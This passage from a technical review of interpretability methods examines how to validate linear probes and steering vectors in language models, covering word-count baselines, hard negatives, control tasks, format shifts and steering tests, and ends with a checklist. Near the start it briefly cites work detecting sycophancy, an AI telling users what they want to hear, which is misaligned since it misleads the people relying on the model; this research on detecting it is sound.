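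Comparing the activations with a weak text baseline would also not have revealed the problem, because they beat a classifier that used only length, hedging words and word frequency by 0.113.

In other studies, the gain ranges from none to large. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested the detection of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classified descriptions by emotion, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) covered sentiment, toxicity and jailbreaks.

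| Concept and measure | Word counts | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of medical evidence, AUROC | 0.789 | 0.718 |
| Sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B, AUROC | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |
| Sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 higher |
| Ten emotions, accuracy | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Sentiment, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The 63.6% for emotion comes from a trained probe, so the result is less favourable to concept vectors than it appears in the table. Choosing the nearest class average, which is more like using a difference of means, gave only 52.1%, less than word counts. For toxicity and jailbreaks, word counts alone reached 0.90 to 0.98, similar to the 0.914 for the bag of words in *AxBench*, so an AUROC of 0.95 on such a task is weak evidence of what the model represents.

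*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the more common label. The second condition matters when accuracy is the measure, since always guessing "positive" is 80% accurate if 80% of the texts are positive.

### Stories that never name the emotion

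Researchers often try to rule out vocabulary effects by banning the concept's name from the texts, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion stories. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether this is enough, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that a small Qwen model wrote under the same instructions. Barenholtz replaced the language model's activations with the average of each story's fixed word vectors, then computed the emotion vectors in the usual way.

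On stories about new topics, these averages separated each emotion from the rest with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the correct emotion among the twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Stories about grief share much of their vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears. These aren't Claude's stories, so the comparison isn't direct, but the result does mean that success on such stories is weak evidence for anything beyond word associations. Barenholtz points out that the method can't reproduce graded tests like the Tylenol one, in which the wording barely changes.

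In the same study, a linear readout from Llama-2-7B's activations accounted for 88% of the variation in places' latitudes, compared with 47 to 54% for two sets of word vectors. But each place's country alone would account for 96%. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. A readout can therefore look precise because it sorts texts into broad groups, and measuring its accuracy within each group shows this.

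### Hard negatives and negation

Hard negatives like those in *AxBench* contain the concept's typical words but not the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives a reason to use them. It traced a sentiment probe back to the internal features that feed it and found one that responded to positive superlatives even in factual proper names, as "best" might appear in a shop's name. Reviews contain few such names, so a test set of reviews wouldn't show the problem.

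*Structured but Silent* (2026) built a test of this kind for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the property that each cue was meant to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text-only classifiers. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on ordinary requests.

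Negation provides another set of hard negatives, but the test needs all four combinations: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". A classifier that counts single words adds up one weight per word. The weight for "not" would have to be negative to move "good" from above the threshold to below it, and positive to move "bad" from below the threshold to above it. No set of weights can do both, so a readout that gets all four right must use more than separate words.

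A test of only one side is much easier to pass. Barenholtz built a pain vector from averaged word vectors and used it to score descriptions of injuries. Painful injuries scored about 0.7, while injuries explicitly described as causing no pain scored between -0.67 and -0.07. An average of word vectors can't represent which word "not" applies to, so this method must have passed because the painless descriptions contain different words.

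### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. They gave each distinct word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained a second probe on these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the probe may have memorised the label for each word.

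Even a difference of means can memorise in this way. Suppose 1,000 words are random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and a random half are labelled A and the rest B. The difference of means adds up a small multiple of every word's vector, positive for A and negative for B. If scores are scaled so that a word's own vector contributes 1 unit to its score, the other 999 contribute noise with a standard deviation of √(999/4,096) = 0.49. The readout would recover about 98% of these random labels. If the words varied in only 100 dimensions, the noise would have a standard deviation of 3.2 and the accuracy would be 62%.

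Control tasks are therefore most useful when a readout labels single tokens and the same words appear in training and testing. When it labels whole texts and is tested on new ones, accuracy with shuffled labels is almost bound to be close to chance, as it was in the experiment with ten emotions (10.6%).

The interpretation of selectivity is also open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that was 94% accurate on real parts of speech and 74% accurate on random labels. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the method's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, since they contain each word's identity, which is enough to look up its label.

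Shuffling labels within groups tests for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the labels' link with position but breaks any other link with the activations. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the sadness vector with too many hospital stories, the equivalent test would shuffle the labels separately among hospital stories and among the rest.

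### A change of format

A vector built from one kind of text may encode the text's format as well as the concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied this in two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using seven relations, such as antonyms or cause and effect. They presented each relation through worked examples in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

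They first computed function vectors, which sum the outputs of the few attention heads that contribute most to the model doing the task shown in its examples. To find these heads, they copied each head's average output into a run with scrambled examples and measured whether the right answer became more likely. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90.

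The researchers then used a different criterion, selecting heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. Adding up these heads' outputs gave vectors that grouped by relation. In each model, at most four heads ranked in the top 20 under both criteria.

To compare the two kinds of vector, they mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and steered the model towards antonyms. For the word "salty", the token that gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B was:

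| Format of the texts behind the vector | Function vector | Format-stable vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The multiple-choice function vector mostly promoted the bracket that begins an answer such as "(d)". This result comes from one word in one model, but the pattern was similar elsewhere. The format-stable vectors usually had smaller effects and did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

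These vectors are sums of head outputs with no mean subtracted, so part of the 0.90 may come from a format-specific offset. Taking the difference of means within one format would cancel that offset, but not an interaction in which the model represents "antonym" differently in each format.

### A change of source

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared emotion vectors from seven sources: stories by three language models, two collections of photographed faces, and two sets of generated images. They tested six emotions in three models that accept both text and images. Within a model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31.

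These vectors nevertheless had similar effects. When the researchers added an image-based vector to Qwen3-VL's activations on photographs of faces, the log-probability of the matching emotion rose by 4.96, and the log-probabilities of the other five emotions fell by an average of 1.43. Text-based vectors produced similar changes, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect.

Two vectors can have a low cosine with each other and still have similar steering effects. Suppose they share a common part and are otherwise orthogonal. If their cosine with each other is 0.25, each can have a cosine of 0.5 with the common part, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the common part produces the effect, steering with either vector moves the activation equally far in the direction that matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors built from seven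 types of prompt differed in direction but steered about equally well on average.

The parts that differ do more harm to a readout, because they add noise to every score and can change which concepts look alike. When Xing and colleagues compared the similarities among the six emotions, the median rank correlation was 0.95 between models with the same source and 0.66 between sources in the same model. In one collection of photographs, disgust moved closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. Jeong used third-person passages in the cross-model study because role-play and first-person writing can shift an emotion vector.

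The most informative test uses texts whose author and format differ from those used to build the vector. Tayebi Arasteh's classifiers failed when the new claims came from a different grading system, and the persistent-emotion probe for Claude, though accurate on held-out dialogues, detected little emotional content in natural documents. Researchers who expect varied inputs can also average vectors from several sources. If each vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the component they all share, and the remainders are orthogonal to each other, the average of four vectors has a cosine of 0.76 with that component.

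### Predicting accuracy on new data

The ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that a whitened version does much better. For two probe directions u and v, and the covariance matrix Σ of the new data, it is

whitened cosine = u · (Σv) ÷ √((u · Σu)(v · Σv))

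The whitened cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new texts. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, the directions (1, 1) and (1, -1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Their whitened cosine is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8, because both scores depend mostly on the first number.

The researchers trained a probe on each of 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender or general language tasks. Within each group, they tested every probe on every dataset and computed its cosine similarity with the probe trained on that dataset. They then measured R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a linear fit on cosine similarity accounts for.

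| Data and model | R², whitened cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gender, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General language tasks, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Their proof explains the straight line. Let s be the separation between the classes in a probe's scores, in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves and the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the whitened cosine is about s/√(4 + s²). The AUROC also rises with s and levels off in nearly the same way:

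| s | Whitened cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Over this range, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.58 times the whitened cosine.

The result requires two classes of about equal size, a covariance that includes the difference between the classes, and probes close to the LDA direction. Computing the covariance from only the variation within classes lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83. With differences of means as probes, R² fell to 0.79, so the rule is much less reliable for the vectors that most concept studies use.

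Building the comparison probe and equalizing the class sizes both require labels for the new data, and with those labels you can measure the AUROC directly. The whitened cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why some probes transfer than for replacing a test on new data.

### Related concepts that rise together

Pain, fear and sadness often occur together and are all unpleasant, so their vectors may overlap. A text that describes pain can then raise the fear score. The overlap can stay hidden if the comparison texts include the related concepts.

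Barenholtz discusses a study of 25 models by Tagliabue and colleagues in which the choice of comparison texts changed how similar the pain vector was to other concepts. Subtracting a set that included fearful and otherwise negative texts gave the pain vector a cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. Subtracting a neutral set gave 0.58 and 0.77. The low values came largely from subtracting the negative texts. Averaged word vectors show the same pattern.

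With the higher cosines, a text with 2 units of pain and nothing else has projections of 2.0 on pain, 1.2 on fear and 1.5 on negative emotion. If the threshold is 1, the readout flags all three as present. Testing each vector only on its own concept against neutral text would not reveal this error.

A full matrix, with a row for each kind of text and a column for each vector, can reveal a vector that scores high on unrelated texts. Each row shows which concepts a readout would report for that text, and each column shows which texts score high on that vector. The "loving" vector in Claude, which scored high on all twelve scenarios, would appear as a column of high values. The diagonal alone, which holds each text's score on its matching vector, isn't enough to distinguish such a vector from a specific one.

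Calculating a separate AUROC for each pair of concepts helps, because an average over all negatives hides the difficult ones. Barenholtz's pain vector, built from averaged word vectors, separated pain from everyday statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, but its AUROC against intense positive experiences was only 0.66 to 0.71.

If two vectors overlap by a known amount, a researcher can partly correct the scores. Let p and f be the true amounts of pain and fear, and let the cosine between the vectors be 0.58. The projections 2.0 and 1.16 then give two equations:

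- p + 0.58f = 2.0
- 0.58p + f = 1.16

The solution is p = 2 and f = 0. The correction assumes that each vector represents only one concept. If the pain vector contains fear because the painful training texts were also frightening, solving the equations doesn't remove the fear.

### Readable but not used

A readout can accurately distinguish two kinds of text by a difference in their activations even if that difference doesn't affect what the model does. Later layers read the residual stream through fixed weights, so changing the activation along a direction has little effect if those weights barely respond to it. The model may also hold the same information along several directions and use only one of them.

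In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a trained probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, and a difference of means also separated them perfectly. But the model made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented things. Adding the difference-of-means vector, which points towards "invented", made it refuse less often.

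Part of that perfect score may come from surface cues. The length of the name's embedding alone, before any layer has processed it, gave 83% accuracy, probably because invented names consist of unusual tokens. The researchers reply that activations also separated famous real things from obscure ones, but obscure names may also consist of unusual tokens.

They also built a refusal direction from the vectors the model uses to predict words like "cannot". Its cosine with the difference-of-means vector was -0.06. Its cosine with a second detection direction, built from words like "Unfortunately", was 0.12, and three other models gave 0.13 to 0.20. The researchers treat this small, consistent value as a signature of the gap between detection and control.

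A simpler explanation is that the two word lists overlap. Both promote "I" and oppose "The", while one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. If the word vectors were all perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The steering results are better evidence for the gap than the angle is.

Turning the second detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. In a smaller trial, other angles worked about as well. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine between separately built detection and control directions doesn't predict which behaviours are easy to steer.

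### What makes a direction affect the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push into three factors. The change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to any movement along the direction. Alignment, from -1 to 1, is how far that reaction favours the concept's words over others. Responsiveness is √(P(1 - P)), where P is the current total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50% but only 0.03 when P is 0.1%, so with equal capacity and alignment, the same movement along the direction has about 16 times the effect on P at 50% as at 0.1%.

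The researchers tested this with difference-of-means vectors for 50 concepts in four models. They called a factor high in the top quarter of cases and low in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the vector could suppress its own concept.

All three factors depend on the context. In most of the models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A single vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, and if it fails to steer one prompt, that doesn't prove the model never uses the direction.

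Capacity also helps explain why trained probes steer poorly. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model. The ordinary probes evidently put weight on directions that help with detection but barely influence the output.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for warning signs in the training texts. Across its 36 sets of questions, some vectors steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on nearly every question, while others had weak effects or moved many answers the wrong way. Two measurements predicted the difference:

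- Agreement: the average cosine between the vector and the difference within each matched pair. The pairs (2, 1) and (2, -1) average to (2, 0) and have an agreement of 0.89. The pairs (1, 3) and (1, -3) average to (1, 0), which is the same direction, but their agreement is only 0.32.
- Separation: how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones.

The second finding seems to conflict with the result for invented names, where separation was perfect but steering failed. The results probably differ because the two studies compared different things. In the 36 sets, the paired texts differed in the answer given, which is the behaviour steering was meant to change. Questions about invented and real things differ in subject, and the model may answer both with equal confidence. Good separation is a good sign for steering only when the two sets of texts differ in the behaviour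 itself.

### Steering against random vectors

The standard test for use is to steer with the concept vector and compare the result with random vectors:

1. Choose a layer, a strength and a measure of the behaviour before looking at the results.
2. Add the concept vector to the activations and record the change.
3. Repeat with many random vectors of the same length.
4. Check how many random vectors have at least as large an effect.

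The number of random vectors limits how strong the evidence from this test can be. If none of 100 random vectors matches the concept vector, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1 in 101. With only three random vectors, it is 1 in 4. Tayebi Arasteh averaged only three random directions when steering along the evidence-grade direction, and drew no causal conclusion.

Beating random vectors is also weak evidence that a vector represents its intended concept. Shafran and Geva found that a model's output is sensitive mainly to about 1% of the available dimensions in any given context. Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random ones, so they disturb the output more whatever they represent. Vectors built the same way for unrelated concepts are a stricter baseline. Xing and colleagues' measurement of the five competing emotions has a similar purpose, because a vector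 that only disturbed the model wouldn't raise one emotion and lower the others.

Steering shows what happens when a researcher pushes activations along a direction, but not whether the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes. Removing the direction tests this more directly. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* removed the space spanned by eight emotion vectors while two small Qwen models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than it did after removing a random space of the same size. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither significant after correcting for the number of tests.

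Yet probes that used only those emotion directions classified the tweets with 89 to 91% accuracy. The directions contained nearly all the information, but the models seemed to depend on them only slightly. A small loss after removing a direction can also mean the model has the same information elsewhere, so removal tests can underestimate how much the model normally uses that direction.

### Concepts with many values

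A vector for "animal" may represent only the animals in the texts used to build it. Suppose every animal adds 1 to a shared dimension and 3 to a dimension of its own. A vector built from cats, dogs and eagles is then (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), where the last dimension belongs to whales. Cats, dogs and eagles each have a cosine of 0.63 with this vector, but whales have only 0.16. Building the vector from 100 animals, still excluding whales, would raise the figure for whales to 0.30. Researchers can detect this problem by leaving some animals out when building the vector and then measuring their cosine with it.

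Appapogu and colleagues apply this principle to steering in *MAXBENCH*, leaving out some values or whole categories, such as all mammals. They replace part of an activation with a point from the method's representation of the concept and let the model continue. A language model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on whether it mentions the concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instruction. A fourth score measures how varied the mentioned values are. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any of them is low. The averages for Gemma-3-1B over six concepts include:

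| Method | Concept | Fluency | Variety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One difference-of-means direction | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Several difference-of-means directions around the concept's average | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Random directions did better than the single difference of means as long as the points lay around the concept's average activation, so more of the gain came from this offset than from the choice of directions. In the three larger models, random directions did much worse, so the choice of directions mattered more.

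The steering method may exaggerate the advantage. Suppose the activation is (10, 0), where 10 is the offset that all activations share. Moving it halfway to a bare direction (0, 2) gives (5, 1), which halves the offset, while moving it halfway to (10, 2), which includes the offset, gives (10, 1) and preserves it. Losing half the offset may account for part of the single direction's low score, and would also explain its poor fluency. Appapogu and colleagues considered adding the direction instead, but found that the texts then kept mentioning the same few values.

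*MAXBENCH* doesn't test detection, so it can't show that a single direction is a poor readout for animals. The cautious approach is to build one vector per value and use the highest score, or to measure the distance to the nearest value's average.

### A checklist for a published readout

The last row of this checklist is necessary for a claim about how the model works, but not for a readout meant only for detection.

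| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How do the two sets of texts differ? | Same topics, author, format and length, and someone read a sample | Each set comes from a different source |
| How did the researchers choose the layer, tokens and threshold? | On texts kept separate from the test | They report the best of many settings on the test set |
| Which mean did they subtract? | The same mean from the vectors and from new activations | They call two concepts opposites because of a cosine taken from the grand mean |
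| Would another sample of texts give the same vector? | High split-half agreement | A few dozen texts and no measure of error |
| How well do word counts do? | Clearly worse, with the same texts and labels | The only baseline is guessing or shuffled labels |
| Does it survive hard negatives? | Results on the same words in another sense, and on all four negation cases | Every negative is about something unrelated |
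| Does it work on another source and format? | A test set with a different author and layout | All the texts come from one generator |
| What else raises the score? | A full matrix of concepts against texts | Only the matching pairs |
| Does it cover values left out of training? | Separate results for unseen values | A few examples stand for a broad category |
| How many flagged texts would be correct in practice? | Precision at the concept's real frequency | Only AUROC, or a test set that is half positive |
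| Does the model use the direction? | Steering beats many vectors for unrelated concepts, and removal has an effect | High accuracy is the only evidence |
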